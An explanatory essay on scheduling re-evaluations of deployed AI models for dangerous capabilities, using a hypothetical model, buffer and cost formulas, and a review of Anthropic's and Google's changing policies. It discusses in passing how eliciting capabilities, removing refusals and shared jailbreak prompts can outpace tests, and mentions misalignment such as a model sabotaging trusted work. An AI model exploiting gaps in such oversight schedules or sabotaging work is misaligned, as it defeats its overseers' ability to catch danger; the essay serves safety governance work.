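# Re-evaluating deployed AI models: one schedule for all risks or a separate schedule for each

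## Why a model that passed its safety tests may need testing again

Before releasing a large AI model, the leading developers test it for abilities that could help someone do serious damage, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Researchers call these tests dangerous-capability evaluations. Since September 2023, companies have published policies that set out what they test for and what they will do if a model scores too high. METR, the research organisation that first proposed such policies, counted twelve of them in its 2025 survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

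A test result describes a model on the day of the test, but people may keep using the model long afterwards. Re-evaluation means testing a model again for dangerous capabilities after its release. There is no agreement on the cadence, the rule for when to do this. A developer could test for every danger at one interval, such as every six months. It could set a separate interval for each risk domain, or class of harm: cyberattack, biological weapons, persuasion, and autonomy (a model's ability to carry out long tasks without human direction). Or it could test whenever something has changed, instead of at fixed intervals.

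### What the tests measure

A hypothetical developer plans to sell a model called Larch as a coding assistant. The developer worries that a criminal gang could use Larch to break into company networks, so its testers build forty practice networks, cut off from the internet, and count how many Larch can get into.

Some ways to look for the same danger take less work. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from an industry body of AI developers, starts with comparing a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already considered safe enough. A "bottleneck" assessment checks for one skill that experts think attackers lack. The most realistic method simulates much of an attack from end to end, as the practice networks do on a small scale.

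The number of networks a model breaks into means little until someone has decided how many would be too many. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets one such threshold at the point where a model could automate a whole attack on a reasonably well defended target, or automate finding and exploiting useful software flaws. Larch's developer consults security experts and sets its own threshold at 24 networks out of 40. Larch breaks into 10, which is below that threshold.

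That is well below the threshold of 24, but the developer won't test again for a while, so it sets an alarm at 16. The gap of eight networks is the safety buffer, and it has to cover any gains Larch makes before the next test. Suppose Larch's usable ability rises by one network a month and the tests come every six months. In the worst case, Larch scores 15 at one test, just short of the alarm, and 21 at the next, which leaves three months to put safeguards in place before it reaches 24. If its ability rises by two networks a month, the same schedule fails, because Larch could go from 15 to 27 and cross the threshold between tests.

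Developers reason similarly. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level unnoticed between assessments. Google says it may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress outruns the buffer between the two levels. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) measured this buffer in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer and tested at every fourfold increase, so that training could safely continue while the tests ran.

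All this assumes that the 10 is a good measure of what Larch can do. A language model by itself produces text. To attack a network, Larch needs a scaffold, which is software around the model that lets it use tools, keep notes and act in many steps. It might get into two networks with a bare prompt and ten with a scaffold. Getting a model to show the most it can do is called elicitation. The usual methods, according to METR, are better prompts, tools, more computing time and fine-tuning (a short round of extra training). Testers may also train away a model's refusals, since a model that refuses to attack can look unable to. So the 10 measures Larch with a particular scaffold and a particular budget, and another team might have got 14.

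### Four ways a result goes out of date

The clearest reason to retest a model is that its developer has changed it. Developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). Freezing fixes the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, so the model learns nothing from its conversations with users. But Larch's developer can train it further and release the new checkpoint, or saved version of the weights, under the old name. Outsiders may not be able to tell, and the Initiative notes that there is little transparency about how often such updates happen. If the developer instead connects Larch to a web browser and to its customers' internal systems, the weights stay the same, but the old score no longer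 applies to the product. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about deployments that gain tools or responsibilities after their first evaluation. The developer knows the date of each of these changes because it makes them itself.

Users can also learn to get more out of unchanged weights, and no particular date marks when this happens. In this process, called elicitation drift, somebody writes a better scaffold or finds a prompt that gets past the refusals, and shares it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts and weaker tools than it will have in later use. The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. Suppose Larch gets into a certain network once in fifty tries. A tester who allows one try will nearly always record a failure. An attacker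 who can make two hundred tries without anyone noticing the failures has about a 98% chance of getting in (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, if the tries are independent). OpenAI accordingly treats the result of a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on ability. Google concedes that other actors may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than it puts into assessing risk.

Sometimes the model and its users stay the same and the test gets better. Larch's testers might discover in the autumn that their scaffold had been stopping it after thirty steps, when several of the networks need forty. They fix the fault and Larch scores 15, as it could have in the spring. No retesting schedule would have caught this, because the faulty test would have returned about 10 however often it was run. Changes to the test also make a higher score on a retest hard to interpret. If the new scaffold relies on a technique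 that nobody had at release, users can now do more with Larch than they could then. If the testers only repaired a fault, Larch was this capable all along and the release decision was based on a score that was too low.

Finally, a score can remain accurate but stop supporting the conclusion the developer drew from it. Ziosi and colleagues stress that capability tests measure what a model can do and do not directly measure the risk it poses. Larch's score could stay at 10 networks while the risk rises because the price of running it falls by nine tenths, a gang that had never used AI starts using it, or hospitals put off their security updates. The risk can also fall. When Google judges whether a release is acceptable, it considers, among other things, what other publicly available models can do. It reasons that its own model adds little risk if equally capable models with few safeguards are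 already available. By that reasoning, a competitor's release could overnight reduce the risk that Larch adds, and no test of Larch would detect the change.

### Testing, reassessing and reporting

If changes in the world can alter a model's risk without altering its test score, rerunning the tests is only part of keeping a safety judgement current. Policies tend to conflate three activities that differ in cost and in the problems they catch.

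Testing again means putting Larch back on the practice networks. The Frontier Model Forum says mostly automated comparisons take days, and bottleneck assessments of models near a threshold take from a few days to a couple of weeks. Reassessing the risk means asking what the existing results now imply. After a real attack in which criminals used Larch, its developer might decide, without a new test, that 10 networks is already too many. A company can publish a report without doing either, by restating its old results and reasoning.

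The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the code includes model evaluation in its commitment to analyse risks, and has separate commitments for deciding whether those risks are acceptable and for reporting to the EU's AI Office.

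Company policies set schedules, but not all of them are for testing. Microsoft, in a passage that METR quotes, promises a light test at least every six months to pick up gains from fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI also has a six-month rule, but it promises only to decide whether to update the report on its most capable models, and it will consider no update necessary if, for example, the model's capabilities have not materially changed. The rule does not require a new test. OpenAI describes lighter tests separately, as something it "may from time to time" run when it updates a model or has reason to think the risk has shifted. The 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* likewise sets a schedule for publishing Risk Reports, which cover all of the company's publicly deployed models and do not come out with each release.

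### Three ways to set the schedule

A uniform cadence applies one interval to every risk domain. The best argument for it is practical, since Larch's developer can book testers, computing time and outside experts a year ahead, and an auditor can easily check whether the tests took place on time. Nobody has to know which risk is changing fastest, or even notice that any has changed. This helps with elicitation drift, which builds up without the developer seeing it.

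Supporters of a domain-specific cadence answer that a single interval will be wrong for at least one risk. Six months was safe for Larch at a rate of one network a month but unsafe at two. If its cyber ability grows at the faster rate and its biological ability at the slower one, an interval short enough for cyber would require unnecessary biology tests. The Frontier Model Forum describes one kind of biology test, in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without a model's help, as extremely resource-intensive. It suggests that developers may do best to run these trials periodically, to gauge the overall risk from AI, instead of for each release. Scheduled tests may not be the right tool for persuasion at all, since OpenAI holds that measures such as monitoring after release address many manipulation risks better than model evaluations before it. The difficulty with separate schedules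 is that someone has to know how fast each risk is changing and keep that estimate current.

The remaining option is to wait for a trigger, an event that calls for re-evaluation regardless of the date. If Larch has the same weights, tools and users as last month, another full test will probably produce the same score, and the testers could have spent the time on a model that had changed. OpenAI gives events of this kind as reasons to reopen its risk assessment: further training that materially changes a model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident. But someone has to notice the event. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), criticising an earlier version of Google's framework, argues that the frequency of tests should not depend on noticing jumps in capability, because by the time a jump is noticed it may be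 too large for the safeguards to handle. This objection is strongest for elicitation drift and much weaker where the developer itself has changed the model.

A developer can combine these rules. In another policy that METR quotes, the South Korean company Naver aims to evaluate its systems quarterly, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Under the EU code, time is one possible trigger point among others, such as training compute and user access. Larch's developer might run cheap automated tests in every domain at one interval and run the expensive trials only when those tests or an incident give reason for concern.

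### The speed of the frontier and the speed of drift

Any interval between tests rests on an estimate of how fast the danger grows, and it is easy to use the wrong estimate. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that after several days of internal tests, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The announcement concerned the frontier, the best ability that any new model reaches. It gave no indication of whether the models OpenAI's customers were already using had become more dangerous.

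Suppose that a year after releasing Larch, its developer releases a successor that gets into 30 of the 40 networks, 20 more than Larch did at release. Over the same year, better scaffolds have raised the original Larch's score from 10 networks to 13. The alarm is set at 16, so at three networks a year Larch would reach it two years after release. Someone who used the rate of 20 networks a year would expect Larch to reach the alarm in under four months, and would schedule its retest based on the progress of newer models.

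The opposite error is also possible. If the developer had released the weights for anyone to download and fine-tune, Larch's usable ability might rise quickly even in a year with no new models. The two speeds are also linked, since a newer model can help people write better scaffolds for an older one.

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for testing after each fourfold increase in effective compute, which tracks new training, and also every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. A later version, which METR quotes, kept a separate trigger for those improvements but extended it to six months' worth. Anthropic said it used calendar time because it did not yet have a metric to estimate their effect more precisely.

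## How scheduling theory would set the interval between tests

Larch's developer could only guess whether six months between tests was short enough. Two rules can replace the guess. One gives the longest safe interval, and the other gives the interval with the lowest total cost. Engineers have used the cost rule since the 1960s to schedule checks on equipment that can fail without anyone noticing, such as standby generators.

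### The buffer rule

Larch's score cannot go above 40 networks, so it is a poor measure of steady growth. Suppose the developer switches to Larch's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in the hours a human expert would need, that Larch completes in half of its attempts. The developer sets the capability threshold at eight-hour tasks and the alarm at four-hour tasks, so the safety buffer is one doubling of the time horizon.

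Write B for the number of doublings in the buffer and d for the number of months in which Larch's usable ability doubles. L is the number of months the developer needs to react, counting the time to run the test, analyse the results and put safeguards in place. In the worst case, Larch scores just under the alarm and reaches the threshold B × d months later. The wait until the next test, T, and the reaction both have to fit into that time:

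T ≤ B·d − L

Suppose a test finds Larch one doubling below the threshold, and the developer needs one month to put safeguards in place. If Larch's ability doubles every 8 months, the developer can wait up to 7 months before the next test. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the limit is 3.7 months. A six-month schedule is safe at the slower rate. At the faster rate, Larch would cross the threshold after 4.7 months, but the safeguards would not be in place until 7 months.

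Both doubling times estimate how fast the frontier improves on cyber tasks, but d has to measure Larch's own drift. If better scaffolds double Larch's time horizon only every two years, the rule allows 23 months between tests, and a developer who used the frontier's 4.7 months would test about six times as often as necessary. The same mistake is dangerous when Larch drifts faster than the frontier. If Larch's usable ability doubles every three months, the rule allows only two months. A developer who used 4.7 months would test after 3.7 months and have safeguards ready 1.7 months too late.

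Sometimes no interval is short enough. If the developer needs four months to react and Larch's ability doubles every three months, the warning comes a month too late even with continuous testing. The developer then needs a wider buffer or safeguards built in advance. A model well below the alarm can go longer without a test than the worst case allows. If Larch scores two hours, it is two doublings from the threshold, and with d at 4.7 months the next test could be 8.4 months away.

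The value of d also depends on how testers measure it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) based its estimate of 4.7 months on tests that allowed models 2.5 million tokens, or short pieces of text, per task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that for models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. That would shorten d from 4.7 months to about 2.9, and the limit on the time between tests from 3.7 months to 1.9.

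### Weighing the cost of testing against the harm

Unlike the buffer rule, inspection theory, a branch of reliability engineering, accounts for the cost of tests. It deals with equipment that can fail silently, so that only a check reveals the failure. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan worked out the basic problem in *Optimum Checking Procedures* (1963), and *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of Nakagawa's textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, gives a modern treatment. For a released model, the silent failure is crossing the capability threshold.

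A round of tests costs c, so testing every T months costs c/T per month. To put a price on the harm, let λ be the chance in any month that the model becomes dangerous, and v the loss for each month that nobody notices. The danger is as likely to begin just after a test as just before the next one, so on average it goes unnoticed for half an interval, T/2. The expected loss per month is therefore λ × v × T/2. Writing a for λ × v gives the total:

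monthly cost = c/T + aT/2

Longer intervals save on tests and add to the expected harm. The total is lowest where the saving from waiting slightly longer equals the added harm, which is where c/T² = a/2. Solving for T gives the square-root rule:

T = √(2c/a)

At this interval the developer spends as much on tests as it expects to lose through harm, and the total is √(2ac). According to the textbook chapter, the same formula appears in inventory theory, where it gives the best time between orders of stock. The formula is an approximation that works well when the model is unlikely to become dangerous between tests.

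Suppose a round of tests on Larch costs $50,000, Larch has a 2% chance each month of becoming dangerous, and each month that the danger goes unnoticed costs society $200,000. Then a is $4,000 and the best interval is five months. At that interval, tests cost $10,000 a month and expected harm is another $10,000 a month.

The square root strongly affects the choice between uniform and domain-specific schedules, because a risk four times as great calls for tests only twice as often. Two domains therefore have to differ a lot before their best intervals differ much. An interval that is wrong by a factor of two in either direction also raises the total cost by only 25%. If the developer tested Larch every ten months, or every two and a half, instead of every five, the monthly total would rise from $20,000 to $25,000.

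### Two domains on one schedule or two

In this example, which uses invented figures, the developer tests two domains, cyber and biology. A round of testing in either domain costs 1 unit. The expected loss rate a is 16 for cyber and 1 for biology, with time measured in years so that the intervals are realistic.

On separate schedules, cyber is tested every 0.35 years at a cost of √(2 × 16 × 1) = 5.66 a year. Biology is tested every 1.41 years at a cost of √(2 × 1 × 1) = 1.41 a year, which brings the total to 7.07. If both domains share one interval, each round costs 2 and the combined loss rate is 17, so the lowest yearly cost is √(2 × 2 × 17) = 8.25, or 17% more. The shared interval is just under six months, which is too long for cyber and much too short for biology.

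This assumes that testing two domains together saves nothing. In practice, the domains can share some of the set-up, such as preparing the model, the computers and the staff. If set-up is half the cost of a single-domain round and the domains share all of it, a joint round costs 1.5 and the shared schedule costs √(2 × 1.5 × 17) = 7.14, almost as little as separate schedules.

A nested schedule does better than either a single schedule or separate ones. The developer tests cyber in every round and biology in every fourth. An average round costs 0.5 for set-up, 0.5 for cyber and a quarter of 0.5 for biology, or 1.125. The interval between biology tests is four times as long, so biology's loss rate counts four times and the combined rate is 16 + 4 = 20. The total is √(2 × 1.125 × 20) = 6.71. Testing biology every third round lowers the total slightly, to 6.66.

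| Schedule | Cyber tested every | Biology tested every | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 4.2 months | 17.0 months | 7.07 |
| Shared, no savings on set-up | 5.8 months | 5.8 months | 8.25 |
| Shared, half of each round is common set-up | 5.0 months | 5.0 months | 7.14 |
| Nested, biology every fourth round | 4.0 months | 16.1 months | 6.71 |
| Nested, biology every third round | 4.2 months | 12.6 months | 6.66 |

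Nesting works best because biology tests never need their own set-up. Cyber needs a round of tests about every four months anyway, and adding biology to one of those rounds costs 0.5 instead of 1. When biology is tested in every fourth round, its share of the yearly cost falls from 1.41 to 1.04, while cyber's stays at about 5.66 because its interval barely changes.

The ranking depends on the share of cost that goes to common set-up and on how far apart the risks are. A single shared interval beats separate schedules once common set-up exceeds about 53% of the cost of a round. It also does well when the risks are closer together. With loss rates of 4 and 1 and half the cost in set-up, separate schedules cost 4.24, while the shared schedule and a nested one that tests biology every second round both cost 3.87. A developer who thinks its risks differ by a factor of four or less gains little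 from giving each domain its own schedule.

It is uncertain how much set-up different domains share. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes a common testing system for nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Running tests in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines cut evaluation time from weeks to hours, which suggests that shared infrastructure has large benefits, at least for automated tests. But a developer builds such a system once, and each later round needs less set-up, so testing domains together saves less. A laboratory trial with human volunteers would share very little set-up with a cyber test.

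### Where the assumptions fail

Nobody knows *a* for any of these domains. A moderate error is tolerable, since an estimate of *a* that is four times too high or too low makes the interval wrong by only a factor of two. But if the estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, the interval is wrong by a factor of ten and the total cost is about five times what it should be. When the probability of failure is unknown, Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (1974) provides a minimax schedule, which minimizes the worst-case cost.

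The risk may also change over time, in which case equal intervals would be a poor fit. In Keller's method, the frequency of checks is proportional to the square root of the current failure rate, so checks should become twice as frequent when the rate quadruples. *Inspection Policies* gives the example of a component whose failure rate rises in proportion to its age. The best first check comes after 206 units of time, and the next three follow at gaps of 102, 85 and 75. A released model could easily show the reverse pattern, drifting rapidly in the first months while users discover what it can do, and more slowly after that.

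The two-domain example treats cyber and biology as unrelated, but a better scaffold or a larger token budget might raise both. If abilities rise together, a developer can use a cheap cyber test as a warning for biology and leave the expensive biology test until cyber scores rise. The evidence that they rise together is mixed. AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models with much larger token budgets than testers normally allow. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on a set of very hard mathematics problems, but by only 0.3 points on a test of medical conversations. On cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at the largest budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. A jump in cyber scores may therefore be a poor guide to how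 well a model can advise on laboratory work, where it gets no such feedback.

Sudden jumps are a serious problem for the buffer rule, which only works if ability grows gradually. When AISI raised the budget of one recent model from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, its time horizon on cyber tasks went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. That is about 2.6 doublings with the weights unchanged, and any user willing to pay could have made the same change on the day of release. A one-doubling buffer based on the smaller budget would have been too small from the start, and retesting every week at that budget would not have helped. The developer should have tested at the larger budget from the beginning.

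The cost rule handles jumps better because it treats the onset of danger as a sudden event, but it only limits how long the danger goes unnoticed. Signs other than test results can also reveal the danger. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* (1980) analyses systems that eventually show symptoms of a failure by themselves, so an inspection is useful only if it comes before the symptoms. For Larch, the symptoms would be reports of real attacks. If such reports usually arrived within a month, a test every five months would rarely be the first warning, and the developer could reasonably spend less on tests and more on monitoring, but only for harms that start small.

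Tests can also miss a danger. If each test has a 50% chance of catching it, the danger goes unnoticed for one extra interval on average, or 1.5T instead of 0.5T, which shortens Larch's best interval from 5 months to 2.9. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* (1996) solves the general problem for tests that make mistakes and take time. But testing more often helps only if each test has an independent chance of catching the danger, which is not the case when the scaffold is faulty.

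A test may also find a dangerous ability but underestimate its level. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a mathematical model of this error in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They place danger on a single scale and take the most dangerous ability that the tests detect as a lower bound on the true level. The error depends on the tests' sensitivity, r. If r is the same at every level, the chance that the estimate falls short by more than x is e^(−rx), and the average shortfall is 1/r.

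If x is counted in doublings and r is 2, a value chosen only for illustration, the average shortfall is half a doubling. That uses up half of a one-doubling buffer before any drift begins. If ability doubles every eight months, the longest safe interval between tests drops from 7 months to 3. There is also a 14% chance that the shortfall exceeds a full doubling, in which case a model that scores just under the alarm has already crossed the threshold. Bova and colleagues ran simulations and did not measure the sensitivity of real tests. They expect sensitivity to be difficult to measure, and they recommend dividing the testing budget between abilities near the current estimate and more severe ones, to limit how long a crossing can go undetected.

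The cost rule is least convincing for irreversible harm. It weighs the price of tests against average losses, and many people would reject that trade where the loss is a pandemic. Reliability engineers faced a similar problem with standby generators in hospitals and nuclear power plants, where a hidden fault does no harm until the mains supply fails and is then very serious. Nakagawa (1980) scheduled checks to keep the chance of a hidden fault at that moment below a fixed limit. *Inspection Policies* sets out the same approach of finding the longest interval that keeps the risk under the limit.

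For a released model, the power cut corresponds to the arrival of someone who wants to misuse it. If Larch has a 2% chance of becoming dangerous each month, the chance that it is dangerous and nobody knows is about λT/2 at any given moment, or 5% at the cost rule's five-month interval. A developer willing to accept only 1% would have to test every month, whatever the tests cost. Under the cost rule, the interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the monthly chance of becoming dangerous. Here it is inversely proportional to the chance itself, and it also depends on how much risk the developer will accept. Biology could change ten times more slowly than cyber and still need equally frequent tests, if the developer's limit for biology were ten times stricter.

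A developer that can withdraw its model quickly may still need such frequent tests. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that quick withdrawal mainly helps with risks that grow steadily, and much less with sudden, severe harm.

### What a round takes in time and money

The reaction time L includes the test itself, and some information on how long testers get is public. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected published figures with an AI model's help and spot-checked them. METR had seven days with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in early 2025 and three weeks with GPT-5 that summer. AISI had eight days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. Another outside evaluator, Apollo Research, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments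 would have taken too long to develop.

Companies allowed these periods before a launch. A thorough round may need longer, though a retest of a released model has no launch date to meet. According to miclchen, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks under the EU code, and AEF-1, a 2025 evaluation standard, has a similar figure for substantially new systems. Testing for that long, about a month, would take up all of L in the earlier example. If safeguards take another month, the longest safe interval falls to 6 months when ability doubles every 8 months, and to 2.7 months when it doubles every 4.7.

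Each attempt at an automated test is cheap, so the expense comes from running many of them. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. McFadyen and colleagues used 71 cyber tasks of this kind with five attempts at each, or 355 attempts per model. At $10 per attempt, testing one model would cost about $3,550.

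Other automated tests fall in a similar range. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one AI agent through eight benchmarks at about $800. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass through a common software engineering benchmark at several hundred dollars, and one through a longer benchmark at over $2,200 with the most expensive model. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates about $9,500 for PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce twenty research papers. Kapoor and Stroebl paid about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts across nine models, and Hugging Face calculates that running everything eight times for reliable results would have cost about $320,000.

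For one model in one domain, then, c is between several hundred and tens of thousands of dollars in computing costs, plus the salaries of the people who design the tests and read the results. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) puts the cost of thorough evaluation of AI capabilities at millions of dollars a year. With Larch's loss rate of $4,000, the developer would run a $3,550 automated round every 1.3 months and a $50,000 round every five months under the square-root rule, so cheap and expensive tests belong on different schedules even within one domain.

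Testers can reduce the number of attempts by stopping a test early. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a program that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it saved 57% to 97% of planned attempts. Savings of that size are less likely in tests for dangerous abilities, where a single rare success may be the important result, so the program requires more data when the success rate appears to be below 1%. Testers can also use fewer tasks, but Hugging Face reports that this cuts the cost of agent tests only by a factor of 2 to 3.5, compared with 100 to 200 for simple question-and-answer tests.

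Falling AI prices would shorten the best interval between tests, but by less if part of the cost is salaries. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. The price fell 13-fold a year on average, and faster just after a score was first reached. If the whole cost of Larch's $50,000 round fell 13-fold, the best interval would shrink by a factor of √13, from 5 months to 1.4. If half of that cost were salaries that stayed the same, the interval would shrink only to 3.7 months.

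Even that is probably too optimistic, because Roodman and Bye measured the cheapest model that could reach the score at each date, and much of the fall in price came from newer models. A retest has to use Larch, at whatever it then costs to run. Cheaper computing also lets attackers afford longer attempts, and AISI found that every doubling of the token budget raised success on cyber tasks by roughly the same amount. If attackers spend their savings this way, testers have to do the same to keep up, and a round of tests costs as much as before. METR (2026), in a note on measuring ability, cites research with a similar finding: a fixed level of performance becomes much cheaper over time, but the best available performance keeps getting more expensive. Falling prices may therefore let a developer run quick screening tests more often without making it any cheaper to find the limit of a model's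 abilities.

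## How developers' testing schedules have changed since 2023

Anthropic and Google both started with numerical schedules for retesting their models, each based on an increase in effective compute and a set number of months. Both have since dropped the compute figure, and Google has also dropped the time interval. These revisions are the best public evidence of which schedules developers found workable, although a policy records only what a company was willing to promise, and the company may test more or less often in practice.

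### Anthropic's change from three months to six

In October 2024 Anthropic still required re-evaluation after a fourfold increase in compute, but it lengthened its time-based interval from three months to six. That interval was meant to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic explained in its changelog that the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

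This is the most direct account any of these companies has given of an interval that proved too short, and it is plausible, because a team with a faulty test does better to repair it than to rerun it every quarter. But the explanation only justifies running thorough tests less often. Anthropic could have run automated tests that need little staff time every three months and a full assessment every six, much like the nested schedule for cyber and biology. It also did not say how much staff time each round took, so outsiders cannot judge whether six months was necessary or just easier.

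In the same revision, Anthropic removed the sixfold safety buffer and a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation, two numbers that outsiders could have used to check its schedule. With a sixfold buffer and tests at every fourfold increase, a model that scored just under the alarm would still have been a factor of 1.5 short of the threshold at the next test. Outsiders can't do this calculation without a stated buffer. Anthropic replaced the numbers with a general requirement to match the effort that adversaries would make, and with informal estimates of how further research would change the results. It considered the science of evaluation too immature to say precisely how large a buffer should be. That is fair, but uncertainty about the buffer is a reason for more caution, and Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests at the same time.

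The longer interval was easier to defend in 2024 than it would be now. Anthropic stated in the same changelog that the models it held under its basic safeguards had not reached potentially harmful thresholds. By 2026 it was maintaining stronger protections against help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and it had set a higher threshold for help with novel ones. The relevant distance for the next biology test is how far a model is from that higher threshold, which may be quite different from how far it is from the autonomy threshold.

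### Why Anthropic counted in months

Anthropic explained that it used calendar time because it had no metric for gains from fine-tuning and tools. That is a good reason to have a time-based schedule, but not to prefer six months to three or to expect gains to arrive steadily. In the AI Security Institute's experiment with token budgets, the whole gain was available on the day of release.

That experiment is also a rough version of the metric Anthropic lacked. A developer can run the same weights with last year's scaffold and budget and then with this year's, and count the doublings between the two results. The developer could do this every few weeks in cyber, where tests are automated and cheap, but not in biology, where the most informative trials need volunteers in a laboratory. The case for using months as a stand-in for the metric has therefore weakened much more in cyber than in biology,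 and a policy that sets one schedule for both does not account for this difference.

### Risk Reports in place of a testing schedule

Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026. The new version, 3.0, replaced the rule for when to run a comprehensive assessment with a requirement to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and found that Anthropic's announcement gave the new reporting schedule but did not mention that the fourfold compute trigger had been removed.

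The latest version of Anthropic's policy in Zhu's collection is 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. Under it, Anthropic documents capability evaluations and their results for each model a report covers, and may analyse similar models together. The policy does not require the results to be new, so a report could miss anything users have learned to make an old model do since it was tested.

Anthropic must publish an analysis between reports in two cases, and both depend on the type of risk. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has publicly analysed in chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment, or automated research. Misalignment means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, for example by sabotaging work it has been trusted with. The second is when it internally uses a model that poses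 significantly greater misalignment or research risks than those already analysed. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish. The internal rule leaves out biological risk, presumably because the people who might misuse a model in that way are mostly outside the company. Neither rule covers cyberattacks or persuasion, and the policy sets no threshold for them.

Neither rule would catch elicitation drift. Suppose Anthropic's policy applied to Larch and a report came out on 1 January. Version 3.4 allows a report to describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so this one might cover nothing after 2 December. On 3 December somebody shares a much better scaffold for Larch. The next report may not appear until 1 July, nearly seven months later, and no off-cycle analysis is due before then because there is no new model. If Larch's usable ability doubled every 4.7 months, it could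 use up a one-doubling buffer well before July.

Anthropic introduced the 30-day allowance so that staff would not have to rush very recent changes into reports meant to be thorough and to stay useful for several months. It gave much the same reason in 2024 for relaxing its schedule from three months to six.

Removing the compute trigger would matter most if AI progress sped up. In an example Anthropic uses to explain another part of its policy, effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so a six-month schedule would require tests before the compute trigger did. If progress doubled in speed, which in Anthropic's example means 81-fold growth in a year, the trigger would require tests after less than four months. The 2026 policy keeps a maximum interval of six months at any speed, and an earlier analysis depends on Anthropic's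 own judgement that a new model is significantly more capable.

### Google's change from numbers to judgement

Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework in May 2024. Google aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It equated a sixfold increase with a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large. One schedule covered all four of its risk domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research.

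Google expressed its safety buffer in the same units as its testing interval. It intended to design its tests so that the alarm would go off while a model was still at least a sixfold increase in compute, or three months of fine-tuning, away from a critical level. This method avoids converting compute or months into a rate of growth for each domain, although someone still has to judge how a sixfold increase would affect a test score. The buffer left little time to react, because a model just short of the alarm at one test could reach the critical level by the next, whereas Anthropic's 2023 figures left a margin of 1.5. Google planned to address this by pausing deployment or development, or by running more precise tests, if safeguards were not ready.

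Version 3.1, from April 2026, no longer includes either number. Google now fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release and uses a less extensive screen for later versions. After each round of post-training (the training that follows the main run), it compares the new checkpoint with the last one it fully assessed. The comparison uses the model's origins, size and scores on general benchmarks, and Google may add light versions of its dangerous-capability tests. Google does another full assessment only if the checkpoint is materially more capable and the gain could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

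This is a sensible way to handle changes that Google makes itself, because the check happens when the weights change and takes little effort. The screen could miss an improvement in one dangerous skill that barely changes general benchmark scores, unless Google also runs the optional light tests.

The framework schedules no tests for a model whose weights stay the same. Google says it learns from incidents and other monitoring after release, and it keeps the option to test more often if progress outpaces the buffer. But the framework gives no normal testing frequency, so outsiders cannot tell when the next assessment will be. It also doesn't specify which rate of progress counts. Google probably means the pace of frontier development rather than drift in a deployed model, because its glossary describes a crossed alert threshold as a cue to prepare for future models.

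### Measuring research ability from the inside

In machine-learning research, unlike in other domains, Google may look at how much AI has sped up the company's own research, in addition to running tests, to judge whether a model is close to a critical level.

Google does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does itself. Its staff use its models for that work every day and have strong incentives to get the most out of them. If they have not sped up their research dramatically, an outsider with the same model is unlikely to do so. The same argument would fail for cyber or biological risks, because Google does not employ thousands of people to carry out attacks. A criminal group, for example, may try harder than Google's testers to get a model to write attack software.

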